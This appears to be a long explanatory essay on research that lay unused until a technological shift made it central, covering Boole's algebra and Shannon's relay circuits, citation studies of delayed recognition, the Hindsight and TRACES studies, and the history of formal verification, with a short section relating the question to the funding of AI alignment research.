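# Enabling research that lay unused until a technological shift made it central

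## What does it mean for research to wait for a technological shift?

Enabling research is work, such as a proof method, a cryptographic scheme or a test bed, that is valuable mainly because it makes other work possible. Researchers sometimes finish it decades before anyone has a practical use for it. Only a small community, if anyone, works with it until technology changes and it becomes essential to other people. A well-known example from computing is the algebra of logic that the English mathematician George Boole published in the mid-nineteenth century.

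Boole published a first version of his algebra of logic in 1847 and the full version in *The Laws of Thought* in 1854. His method, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Algebra of Logic Tradition*, was to translate statements into equations, solve them, and translate the solution back into words. The symbols stand for classes of things and obey the ordinary laws of algebra, with one addition, XX = X. (The things that are red and also red are just the red things.) By 1854 Boole also held that one could check an argument by giving the symbols only the values 0 and 1. He wanted to find the laws by which the mind reasons, and his work had nothing to do with machines. Burris (2022), in *Annotated Logic Chapters from Boole’s Algebra of Logic*, judges that he offered no significant insight into the mind.

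Claude Shannon's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1937), applied the algebra to relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Shannon looked after an early mechanical computer whose control circuit had about a hundred relays, according to *Mathematical Theory of Claude Shannon*, a history by MIT students Chiu, Lin and colleagues. Telephone exchanges had racks of hundreds and thousands, according to *lost generation the relay computers* (2017). Engineers designed such circuits by what Shannon called "cut and try", meeting one requirement and then adding parts until they had met the rest. This was slow, seldom gave the simplest circuit, and often left hidden, unintended paths for the current.

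Shannon wrote 0 for a closed circuit and 1 for an open one, a plus sign for two circuits in series and a product for two in parallel. In this notation, every theorem in the logic of propositions becomes a theorem about relay circuits. For example, X + XY = X means that a contact X in series with a parallel pair, X and Y, does the same thing as X alone, so the designer can leave out the pair. In one of the thesis's worked examples, a few lines of this algebra reduce a circuit from thirteen contacts to six.

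Popular accounts tend to stop there. *Engineering*, a page on a website devoted to Boole, describes engineers rapidly applying Shannon's ideas to telephone switching. But Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the Engineer’s Mind-Set to Boolean*, found that the method at first worked in only a small number of situations, and that engineers had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how. *The engineer's "peculiar sort of frustration" with Shannon's Boolean algebra*, also by Bullynck, puts the delay at about a decade. The 2019 study's evidence comes mostly from Bell Labs, MIT and Harvard, so it covers only part of the United States, but it is a better guide than the popular accounts because it draws on the engineers' own papers, reports and patents.

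### Some terms

A method's *dormant period* is the time between its publication and its wide use. For Boole's algebra, this was more than ninety years, counting the eighty-three between *The Laws of Thought* and Shannon's thesis and the decade Bullynck gives between the thesis and wide use.

A *technological shift* is a change in what people can build, or can do cheaply, that happens fast compared with research. The growth of telephone switching is a rather slow example. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how the available machines determine which ideas in computing succeed, gives a quicker one. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips (GPUs).

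A *bottleneck* is the part of a process that limits the whole, so improving any other part helps little. In an ordinary processor, it is often the single channel to memory, because the processor can't do arithmetic faster than the numbers arrive. A *missing complement* is something a method needs before it is useful, such as faster computers, data, a standard, or trained people. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives the example of advances in computer graphics, which had no widespread effect until suitable hardware for drawing three-dimensional images became common.

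*Lead time* is how long research takes to produce a usable result, however much money is spent. Engineering has lead times too: according to Hooker, a new chip typically takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million. Long lead times often come from *serial work*, whose steps must be done in order, so adding people does not shorten it much. The logician William Stanley Jevons could not repair Boole's definition of addition until Boole had published it, and he then took years to settle the axioms of the repaired system. A funder who notices the bottleneck late cannot make up the lost time by hiring more people.

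### Unnoticed, unused, or too expensive

A method can "sit on the shelf for fifty years" for quite different reasons. One possibility is that nobody noticed the work. In 1886 the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce saw that electrical switches could carry out logical operations, and circuit diagrams for such a machine survive in the papers of his former student Allan Marquand. Neither man published on it, according to History of Information's *Shannon's "Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits"*, and the idea seems to have gone no further than the drawings.

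Boole's algebra was never obscure in that way. From 1847 until after the First World War, versions of it were the most developed form of mathematical logic, and the German logician Ernst Schröder wrote three volumes on it. But it had no engineering use, and more publicity in 1870 would not have given it one.

Other research is wanted but not yet practical to apply. Ivan Sutherland did pioneering research on virtual reality at Harvard with money from several defence agencies. Firms such as General Electric set up programmes to build on it, but realised that products were many years off. Formal verification was in the same position for much of its history. It means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program or design meets a stated requirement.

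People who study late recognition mostly count citations. Citation counts can identify a paper that nobody read for thirty years, but they are much less useful for identifying a theory that researchers in its field cited widely and no one outside it could use.

### Why a method lies idle

The simplest reason research waits is that nobody needs it yet. Chiu and colleagues explain the fate of Shannon's forerunners this way. In their account, the link between logic and circuits was not hard to grasp, but for fifty years there was no opportunity to use it. Funders can do little about that, but they can keep the knowledge alive cheaply through textbooks, courses and a few academic posts. Boole's logic survived in much this way, though nobody planned it. Logicians dropped the algebraic approach after the First World War, yet Shannon still learned it as an undergraduate, in a philosophy class at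 the University of Michigan.

Research can also wait because a method that works and is needed takes more effort to apply than it saves. This was true of Shannon's algebra during its first decade, and Bullynck finds that it became generally useful only once engineers had standard situations to apply it to. The remedy is to make the method easier to use by developing tools, standard parts and shortcuts. One such shortcut was the grid that Maurice Karnaugh published in 1953, which lets a designer simplify a logical expression by eye.

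Neural networks were held back by missing complements, namely suitable hardware and software. Hooker dates backpropagation, the procedure that trains them, to 1963, and the design that later worked well on images to 1982. But training a network with many layers on an ordinary processor quickly exhausted the bandwidth to memory, and researchers had no suitable programming language until Matlab appeared in 1992. A funder can try to pay for the complement, but this can cost far more than the research, and it can fail. Thinking Machines, which made a parallel computer called the Connection Machine in the 1980s, went bankrupt after its initial money from DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran out. Most of the specialised machines built in those years suited logic programming, a rival approach to AI, better than neural networks, which eventually became practical on chips developed for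 video games.

Trained people can be the missing complement too. Shannon later said that "no one else was familiar with both fields at the same time", meaning logic and electrical engineering. That is too strong, because the Soviet physicist Vladimir Shestakov had studied both telephone systems and the algebra of logic, and reported the same connection in 1935. Still, very few people knew both fields, and a fellowship or joint course to train more of them is cheap to fund.

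The line between a method that costs too much and one that lacks a complement is blurred, since graphics chips made neural networks both possible and cheaper. For a funder, the practical question is whether the next dollar should go into the method or into something else the method needs.

Opinion can also keep a method unused. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on systems of explicit logical rules, and their favourite programming languages made neural networks awkward to write. The newsletter essay *Technology changes fast* starts from a story that a comedy website for programmers ran as late as December 2006, in which expertise in neural networks was the joke. The remedy for such fashions is funding that does not depend on the approval of most researchers in the field. The National Research Council credits the US government with something close to this, because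 it kept funding basic AI research after IBM and AT&T had scaled theirs back. But those firms cut back because marketable results might be more than a decade away, so the episode is better evidence that the government was patient than that it resisted fashion. The government also cut funding for machine translation and, for a time, speech recognition.

A technological shift can remove any of these obstacles. Telephone exchanges created a need for Boole's algebra. Graphics chips gave neural networks the hardware they had lacked and made them cheaper to run. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network trained on such chips, recognised images so well that opinion turned in favour of the method. A funder acting before the shift has to know which obstacle applies, because subsidising better tools is wasted if nobody needs the method, and a prize or a conference doesn't help if nobody can afford to run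 it.

### Why the question arises for alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. It includes ways of training a system, interpreting its internal workings and monitoring what it does once people rely on it. AI systems change quickly. Neural networks went from being the subject of that 2006 joke to dominating image recognition in under six years, and developers now replace their leading models within months, so a team that spends three years on a method for one kind of system may finish when people are using another. Researchers also proposed ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors when hardly any such systems existed to try them on. A good deal of alignment research is therefore enabling research done ahead of need, whether or not its funders think of it that way. The consequences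 of being late may also differ from the older cases. Telephone engineers who lacked Boole's algebra still built exchanges that worked, though clumsier ones, whereas developers who lack a way to check a powerful AI system may deploy it unchecked.

### Two claims to test

The argument for paying early rests on two claims, and stories like Boole's seem to support both of them until one looks closely.

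One claim is that early work led to better or earlier results than if nobody had started until the need was obvious. The work of Akira Nakashima, who designed relay circuits at the Japanese company NEC, complicates this claim. Nakashima began from the designs of earlier engineers and arrived at a set of rules which, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Switching Theory/Relay Circuit Network Theory/Theory of Logical Mathematics*, was exactly Boolean algebra. Nakashima had never heard of Boole. Yamada's (2004) study of early switching theory in Japan, *日本における初期のスイッチング理論の研究*, dates the first of Nakashima's papers on relay circuits to 1934 and the algebraic design method, worked out with Masao Hanzawa, to 1936, two years before Shannon's results appeared in a journal. An engineer working on a practical problem had therefore taken only about two years to rediscover algebra that had been available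 for eighty years.

Engineers did benefit from an active community of logicians. Shannon could take theorems from them ready-made, and in 1952 the logician Willard Quine contributed a result that helped circuit designers simplify their expressions. But it is hard to argue from this case that Boole's head start saved engineers more than a few years. Charles Babbage's 1837 design for a programmable computer gives even less support to the claim that early research saves time later. Hooker finds no continuous path from it to modern machines, whose builders rediscovered the main ideas a century later.

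The other claim is that someone could have picked out the work beforehand from the other candidates for funding. In 1854 nobody could have funded Boole for the sake of relay circuits. But by 1886 Peirce had seen the connection, and in 1910 the physicist Paul Ehrenfest proposed applying logic to telephone exchanges. A well-read funder might have acted on that proposal a quarter of a century before Shannon. This kind of foresight seems to become possible partway through the dormant period, when the need is emerging but not yet pressing.

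The sources disagree about how predictable the rise of neural networks was. *Technology changes fast* holds that nobody in 2006 could have predicted which approach to AI would catch on, or whether any would, and suggests that it might be wiser to put $10,000 into each of a hundred ideas than $100,000 into each of ten. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on research in the era of large language models, is more hopeful, and advises researchers to anticipate new hardware and write algorithms for it before it is widely available. Hooker's account partly supports the hopeful view, since a series of essays from the early 1980s had already argued, correctly, that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. But a funder at the time would also have seen a good argument for building parallel machines for logic programming, and that work received the funding.

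Survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from the cases that succeeded, makes both claims look stronger than they are. Historians of computing write about Boole because Shannon used his algebra, and nobody writes the history of the algebras that engineers never used. Even the National Research Council, in a careful report, relies on what it calls "select examples", and it concedes that when results take decades, it is hard to tell midway whether a programme is working.

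Either claim can be true without the other. If early work matters but nobody can pick it out, a funder should spread small grants widely. If people can pick it out but others would redo it in time anyway, the funder can wait. Funding one line of alignment research over others now makes sense only if both claims hold for it.

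## How common is late recognition, and can it be predicted?

A funder's ability to pick out such work beforehand depends partly on how common it is. If a tenth of all neglected research later proved important, a funder could back neglected research almost at random. Most of the figures come from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and their citations. A smaller group of studies traced finished inventions back to the research behind them.

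### Counting with thresholds

Bibliometricians call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if hardly anyone cites it for years and then many people suddenly do. The term comes from Anthony van Raan of Leiden University, who had heard a number of scientists say that their papers would be ignored for a while because they were ahead of their time. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) searched a database of about 20 million articles for papers that averaged at most one citation a year over five to ten years, excluding self-citations. He then counted each paper's citations over the next four years. The lowest class in his results starts at 21 citations, or a little over five a year.

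Of about a million articles from 1988, 41 were neglected for ten years and then collected between 21 and 30 citations in the next four. Another seven collected more than 30. Van Raan estimated that 100 to 1,000 articles a year would count if the period of neglect could be shorter or less complete. The usual figure of 0.01 per cent, which appears for example in Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023), matches the low end of that range, or 100 in a million.

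Van Raan also fitted a formula to his counts. The number of qualifying papers falls with the 6.6th power of the later citations required, so doubling that requirement cuts the count by a factor of nearly a hundred. Doubling the required years of neglect cuts it by a factor of six or seven. Estimates of how common late recognition is therefore depend heavily on the thresholds the researcher chooses.

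In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) searched the 450,000 papers in the 1980 edition of the Science Citation Index for ones that were rarely cited for five years and highly cited over the next fifteen. They counted a paper as highly cited if it received at least 50 citations or ten times the norm for its journal. They found 1.3 such papers per 10,000, according to the literature review in *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*. That is about sixty papers, and they concluded that real cases are rare.

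Eugene Garfield, who founded that index, introduced the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 paper that other researchers cited only ten times in 25 years. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, call that paper a clear sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria because it received 20 citations between 2007 and 2010, but van Raan's lowest class started at 21 citations. The paper also fails the test that Garfield proposed, partly because he cited it so often.

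### A measure without thresholds

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted a measure that needed no such choices. They calculated a score called the *beauty coefficient*, B, for 22.4 million papers from the Web of Science, a database covering most fields, and about 385,000 from the journals of the American Physical Society.

To calculate it, plot a paper's citations in each year after publication, and draw a straight line from the count in year 0 to the count in the peak year. For every year up to the peak, take the gap between the line and the actual count, and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum of the results:

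B = sum, for t = 0 to m, of (L(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

where c(t) is the number of citations in year t, m is the peak year, and L(t) = c(0) + (c(m) − c(0)) × t/m is the height of the line.

Suppose a paper gets one citation a year in years 0 to 9 and 21 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, from 1 to 21, so the gap is 0 in year 0, 2 in year 1, 4 in year 2, and so on up to 18 in year 9. Dividing each gap by 1 and adding the results gives B = 90. A paper whose citations climb steadily along the line (1, 3, 5 and so on) has no gaps, so B = 0. The division lowers B considerably for papers that get early attention. With three citations a year instead of one before the same peak, the gaps add up to 81, and dividing each by 3 gives B = 27. Papers that rise quickly and then level off get negative scores.

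Ke and colleagues also date what they call the awakening to the year when the actual count is furthest below the line. In the first example, this is year 9, just before the jump.

The B scores form a continuous range, with no gap or hump separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Ke and colleagues contrast this with earlier claims that sleeping beauties are extraordinary, though van Raan had already written that his formula describes a continuous distribution. Their study adds broader coverage and evidence that chance does not explain the high scores. When they shuffled the citations among the physics papers while preserving chronological order, the highest B was 30, whereas in the real data a 1951 paper on magnetic compounds scored 1,722.

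The 2015 study's data do not appear to support the claim in Works in Progress that it raised van Raan's estimate at least a hundredfold. The top 1 per cent of papers have a B of about 33 or more, but every ranking has a top 1 per cent, so this does not show that 1 per cent of papers were recognised late. *Delayed Recognition*, a study of papers that later authors cite together, points out that B has no parameters but the user still has to choose a cut-off. The imaginary paper with a B of 90 would be well inside the top 1 per cent, although 21 citations in its best year is only a modest success.

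The measure does have a practical advantage over van Raan's method. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* reports that B hardly changes as a database grows, whereas van Raan's method, applied to a different dataset, missed some of the papers he had once identified. *SciSciNet*, an open dataset for research on science, now includes B for 52.7 million papers.

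### Which papers, and who took them up

These are the six highest scores in the Web of Science:

| Paper | Published | Awakening | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on preparing graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Patterson, on measuring particle size with X-rays | 1939 | 2004 | 5,923 |
| Cassie and Baxter, on how liquids wet porous surfaces | 1944 | 2002 | 5,168 |
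| Turkevich, Stevenson and Hillier, on making colloidal gold | 1951 | 1997 | 4,273 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |

The 1958 graphite oxide paper is a very pure example of enabling research because it is a recipe. Half a century later, people wanted the compound as a starting material for graphene, a very strong form of carbon. The score implies that the paper received at least four hundred citations in its most-cited year. Nobody could have funded the work in 1958 with graphene in mind. Alessandro Flammini, who co-wrote the study, says in an Indiana University press release, *Like Sleeping Beauty, some research lies dormant for decades, study finds* (2015), that the applications of some studies are "simply unforeseen at the time".

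Thirteen of the fifteen highest-scoring papers awakened between 1994 and 2007, probably partly because the scientific literature was growing and there were more researchers to cite any given paper. But most of the fifteen are about surfaces, thin films, emulsions or small particles, which suggests that the growth of nanotechnology revived several of them together. Ke and colleagues also found that the top papers in the physics journals fall into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic have remarkably similar citation histories.

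According to the press release, the fields with the most delayed recognition were physics, chemistry, multidisciplinary science, mathematics, and general and internal medicine. Two of the top fifteen papers were in statistics. Ke and colleagues took the top 0.1 per cent of papers and calculated each field's share, so a field can rank high just by publishing a lot.

Their most useful finding for a funder is that, for about 80 per cent of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields. One example is a 1977 anthropology paper by Wayne Zachary on a small group that split in two. Almost nobody noticed it for about thirty years, until network scientists adopted its map of the group's social ties as a standard test for their methods. The 80 per cent figure covers all of a paper's citations and doesn't identify who noticed it first, so it is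 not quite a count of awakenings that began in another discipline. Still, it fits the story of Boole and Shannon, and it suggests that a panel of specialists in the paper's own field is badly placed to judge its later value.

### What citation counts miss

Citations measure acknowledgement, which can differ greatly from use. Pearson's 1901 paper introduced what became principal components analysis, a way of summarising many variables with a few. Works in Progress points out that every basic statistics course taught the technique by 2002, when the paper "awakened". Fisher's exact test, a standard check for association between two categories, and the Monte Carlo method, which solves hard problems by random sampling, were also in routine use long before citations to their founding papers took off, in 2006 and 2004 respectively. For methods like these, B greatly exaggerates the dormant period.

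The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete is fourteenth on the list, with an awakening in 1994. Physicists had argued about it from the start, but they had no way to test it until John Bell's theoretical work in 1964 and then better lasers made that possible.

Green fluorescent protein was closer to being dormant. Osamu Shimomura's team first reported it in 1962, after finding it in a jellyfish, and people caught 85,000 jellyfish over nineteen summers to get enough of it to study. Shimomura later said he had known of no use for it. In 1992 other researchers cloned the gene, and two years later Martin Chalfie and colleagues showed that the protein could serve as a glowing marker inside living organisms. It is now a routine tool in cell biology, but that use depended on having the cloned gene and on someone seeing what to do with it.

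### Working backwards from inventions

Another way to measure the value of early research is to trace the new ideas in a working device back to their sources. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense did this for twenty weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, from the Polaris missile to a night-vision scope. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT*, in 1969.

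Teams of scientists and engineers spent about three months on each system. They compared it with its predecessor, picked out the knowledge the predecessor had not used, and traced this back to "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. Of the 710 events they described, they classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. They classed only about two events (0.3 per cent) as undirected science, meaning research meant only to extend knowledge. The department had paid for more than 85 per cent of the new knowledge.

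Much of the work was also done after engineers had begun developing the system, including about 41 per cent of the events for the Lance missile and about 60 per cent for Minuteman II. Basic research on an assigned problem took around nine years to be used in a weapon, while some of the undirected research took twenty or more. On these figures, it looks sensible for a funder to wait for a need and then pay generously.

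The National Science Foundation, which largely funds research without a practical goal, commissioned a reply from a research institute in Chicago. The reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique that traps molecules in a frozen gas. The institute's researchers classed about 70 per cent of the events they traced as "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, and concluded that all five innovations originated in such research.

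The usual explanation for the disagreement is the time window. Hindsight's teams counted only work done after 1945, roughly the twenty years before the study, whereas the TRACES researchers went back much further. According to a 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened twenty years before an innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. A twenty-year window therefore excludes a much larger share of the non-mission events.

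That can't be the whole explanation, though. In TRACES, 70 per cent of events were non-mission. If the other 30 per cent are all treated as mission-oriented, applying Hindsight's window would leave 21 non-mission and about 19 mission-oriented events out of every hundred. The non-mission share would fall to a little over half, still far above Hindsight's figure.

The choice of cases must account for much of the rest. Hindsight studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon and followed them through development. TRACES covered new kinds of invention, all of them civilian, and stopped at their introduction, before much of the engineering takes place. Each TRACES team also classified its own events without a detailed common scheme, and some of what the teams called non-mission research might have counted as technology under Hindsight's definitions.

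Hindsight has a problem too, because it gave every event the same weight. The transistor was one of its few events from basic science, as the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article notes, and it counted for no more than any other. The article defends the twenty-year window because, for many of the systems, the number of events was already falling well inside it. But the teams were looking for what was new since the previous system, so they would tend to find recent work.

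Each sponsor got a result that supported its own budget. Even so, the Defense Department's final report is fairly candid, and its preface says the study "did not examine the role of basic science". The two results are also compatible. Improving a known kind of device seems to draw mostly on recent, directed work, while creating a new kind seems to draw on older work that nobody directed towards it.

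Comroe and Dripps (1976), in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*, tried to address the suspicion that researchers in such studies pick convenient cases. They asked specialists to choose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous thirty years, then identified 529 key articles behind them. Of these, 41 per cent reported research that had no clinical aim when it was done. The US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of basic biomedical research, published the full report. The result falls between those of Hindsight and TRACES, but the articles were still judged to be "key" by people who knew which advances had followed. Like those two studies, this one starts from successes, so it can't show how much comparable research produced no advance.

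In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) counted the citation steps between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles, without selecting particular cases. A paper that a patent cites is one step away, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. Eighty per cent of the articles that had been cited at least once linked forward to a later patent, and 61 per cent of the patents linked back to an article. The typical distance was two to four steps.

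This is good evidence that most science and most patented technology are connected, but weak evidence that any particular paper was needed. If each paper cites thirty others, three steps back can reach 27,000 papers, few of which will have made a difference to the invention. Patent citations also mainly help mark out what the patent legally covers, and only incidentally record where the inventor got the idea.

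### Picking winners in advance

Any one neglected paper is unlikely to be recognized later. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) counted 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52, or about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) estimated the chance for medical papers at about one in a thousand, but it included papers with a few early citations. Early neglect is therefore very weak evidence of hidden value, and a researcher who appeals to it needs some other argument.

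Whether a paper is found again can also depend on chance. The most extreme case in van Raan's 2004 study was a 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans, which went ten years without a citation. After Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the effect it described, a colleague remembered the paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

Ke and colleagues report that standard citation models rule out late recognition, because in all of them a paper either starts collecting citations early or never collects many. They also found no way to predict when a neglected paper would become widely cited or what would cause it.

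*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (Kedrick, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most promising recent work with the index. It used 34 million papers to build networks of scientific concepts, linking two concepts when they first appeared in the same paper. Sometimes a new link closes a ring of concepts but leaves a gap in the middle, where nobody has yet made the obvious connections. Leonard Adleman's 1994 demonstration that DNA molecules could solve a routing problem closed such a ring of five concepts. Another paper filled the gap about two years later by connecting DNA computing to Boolean circuits.

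Fewer than one paper in a hundred opens a gap like this. These papers get fewer citations in their first five years than other papers with new combinations of concepts, but more over twenty years, and they score higher on delayed recognition. Because the ring closes when the paper appears, a funder could in principle look for this sign early, but it is a weak one. Gap-opening papers have 57 per cent higher odds of reaching the top 1 per cent by citations than papers with no new combination, so their chance is still under 2 per cent.

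Expert opinion also has a mixed record. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering examined a sample of Hindsight's important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts. The researchers and their peers had known what each other was trying, but disagreed sharply about the approach that was eventually used. In each case the successful researcher left the group and found funding elsewhere. The report recommended keeping several sources of funding for every field.

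Forecasting which topics will gain late recognition may be easier than picking individual papers. Papers on one topic tend to gain recognition together, and some depended on a specific advance, such as a better laser. A funder in the 1970s could have known that tests of quantum mechanics needed better equipment, even without knowing when it would arrive. But this is an inference from research that was eventually recognized. Neither Ke and colleagues nor Kedrick and colleagues tested whether anyone can make such forecasts.

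## Why did formal verification stay on the margin for fifty years?

Formal verification is a good test of the four explanations for idle research: nobody needs it yet, it takes more effort than it saves, something it depends on is missing, or opinion is against it. The computer scientists Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare published the basic method between 1967 and 1969. Within a few years the US military wanted it and was paying for it. According to a 2002 book review in American Scientist, programmers still seldom tried to prove large programs correct, and relied on testing and patching.

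### A proof about three lines of code

Floyd's 1967 paper attached statements to points in a program's flowchart, each describing what must be true whenever the program gets there. Two years later Hoare turned this idea into rules for reasoning about the text of a program. The basic unit is the Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

This means that if the precondition P is true when the program C starts, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true at the end. For example, here is a program that swaps two whole numbers, x and y, without using any extra storage:

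```
x := x + y
y := x − y
x := x − y
```

The sign := means "work out the right-hand side and store the result under the name on the left". If x and y start with the values a and b, the precondition is "x = a and y = b" and the postcondition is "x = b and y = a".

The proof works backwards from the postcondition. Hoare's rule for an assignment is that whatever should be true of the variable afterwards must be true of the right-hand side beforehand, so each step is a substitution:

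- Before the third line, x − y = b and y = a.
- Before the second line, put x − y in place of y. This gives x − (x − y) = b, which is just y = b, and x − y = a.
- Before the first line, put x + y in place of x. This gives y = b and (x + y) − y = a, which is just x = a.

The last line is the precondition, so the program works for every pair of whole numbers, including pairs nobody would think to test. Loops are harder because someone has to find an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and separately prove that the loop ends.

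Even this small proof has a gap. As American Scientist's reviewer points out, two names in a program can refer to the same place in memory. If x and y do, and the number stored there is 5, the first line changes it to 10 and the second changes it to 0, so the program erases the number it was meant to move. The proof holds only if changing x doesn't change y, and the precondition should have included that requirement. In a large program, somebody has to rule out every such overlap, which makes the proof much more tedious than most mathematics.

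### What the computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. People usually supply the main ideas, and the program fills in some of the routine steps and rejects any step that doesn't follow.

The best-known result in software verification is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. In 2009 its developers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that its C code meets an abstract specification. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues state that they assumed the correctness of the compiler that turns C into machine instructions, some hand-written assembly code, the hardware, and the code that starts the machine. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a later article by the team,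 reports that further proofs covered the machine instructions on one type of processor, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler, though they still have to trust the proof assistant and the specification.

Within those limits, proof seems to remove errors. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes researchers who tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. In about six years of processor time on CompCert, a verified compiler, they found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

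### The attack of 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that formal verification was bound to fail. In their view, a proof alone settles little, and a theorem becomes credible because many people have worked with it. Its author explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If people find the theorem interesting, they restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Mistakes come to light along the way, though this can take time. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group reached contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's error.

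De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs get no such attention because they are long, shallow and dull. The proof of even a small program could fill dozens of pages, and nobody would read it for pleasure or borrow from it. Real specifications, they added, are often about as long as the programs and change daily. The French national railway's payroll alone needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They saw no reason to think that a proof would still hold after a single line of the program changed, and noted that nobody had yet verified a working system.

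Pomerantz and Glazer were among the readers who congratulated De Millo, Lipton and Perlis in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). The same set of letters includes a long reply by W. D. Maurer, who taught program verification at George Washington University. Maurer pointed out that people trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and could learn to trust a proof checker in the same way. A changed program also keeps much of its old proof, because the unchanged subroutines still meet their own preconditions and postconditions.

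A shared proof checker is a good answer to the argument about social processes. Thousands of different proofs can go through it, so many people have a reason to look for mistakes in it, and they can give the checker and the specification the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues wanted. Leslie Lamport also wrote to the journal, in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). In a later note on that letter, he says that their paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. In his view, it offered a choice between ignoring verification and believing in a naive version of it.

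Other parts of the attack have held up better. Maurer agreed that nobody can prove a specification matches what users want. A verified program might still post a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it. On cost, Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, but admitted that the proof would not be worth the money.

Richard Hill, who worked for the market research firm A.C. Nielsen, sent in figures from a survey of 69 data-processing departments. Staff spent 48 per cent of their time maintaining and improving existing programs, but only 17 per cent of that time, or about 8 per cent of the total, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Once a program was in use, even perfect proofs that took no effort would have saved these departments very little time. Hill preferred a program with two bugs now to a perfect one next year. The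 survey did not cover weapons or aircraft, but it suggests that most customers in 1979 had no great need for proof.

It is harder to show that the paper itself held the field back. The US Department of Defense was the field's richest customer, and in 1980, a year after the paper appeared, the official in charge of its computer security made verification the main technology that his programme supported. De Millo and Lipton returned to the paper's argument in 2026, after AI had begun to write proofs.

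### A customer with a real need

The military's problem began in the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at the same time. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that as a trainee at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, he and some colleagues wrote a program that took over the operating system to make room for their own work. They did it out of impatience, but a spy could have done the same. The Air Force wanted to keep secrets on computers that people without clearance also used.

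In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James Anderson reported that no existing system could do this safely, and that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history based partly on interviews with the people involved, the panel noted that every team that had tried to break into an existing system had succeeded, and thought that patching the holes was probably futile. Even a system that survived such a test might simply have faced unimaginative attackers. The panel proposed an $8 million research programme.

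Its central idea was the security kernel. Designers would put all access decisions into one small piece of software that checked every request for data, so only this piece needed a proof. An early demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions.

A proof also needs a definition of "secure". David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the Mitre Corporation, proposed two main rules. Nobody may read anything above their clearance, and a program with access to secret data may not write to a less secret file. The second rule guards against a Trojan horse, a program that does its official job while quietly copying secrets to where a spy can read them. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts out secure and every permitted change respects the rules, which in effect made security the kind of invariant that a proof about a loop needs.

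Real machines did not fit the rules neatly. A program that prints documents at every level of secrecy has to break the second rule, so the designers had to exempt it and then prove that it was trustworthy too. Programs could also leak secrets without writing anything. Suppose a program with top-secret access either opens an unclassified file or leaves it alone. Another program can tell which, because it can't change the file while the first has it open, so the first can pass it a secret one bit at a time. Designers slowed these "covert channels" but could not get rid of them all.

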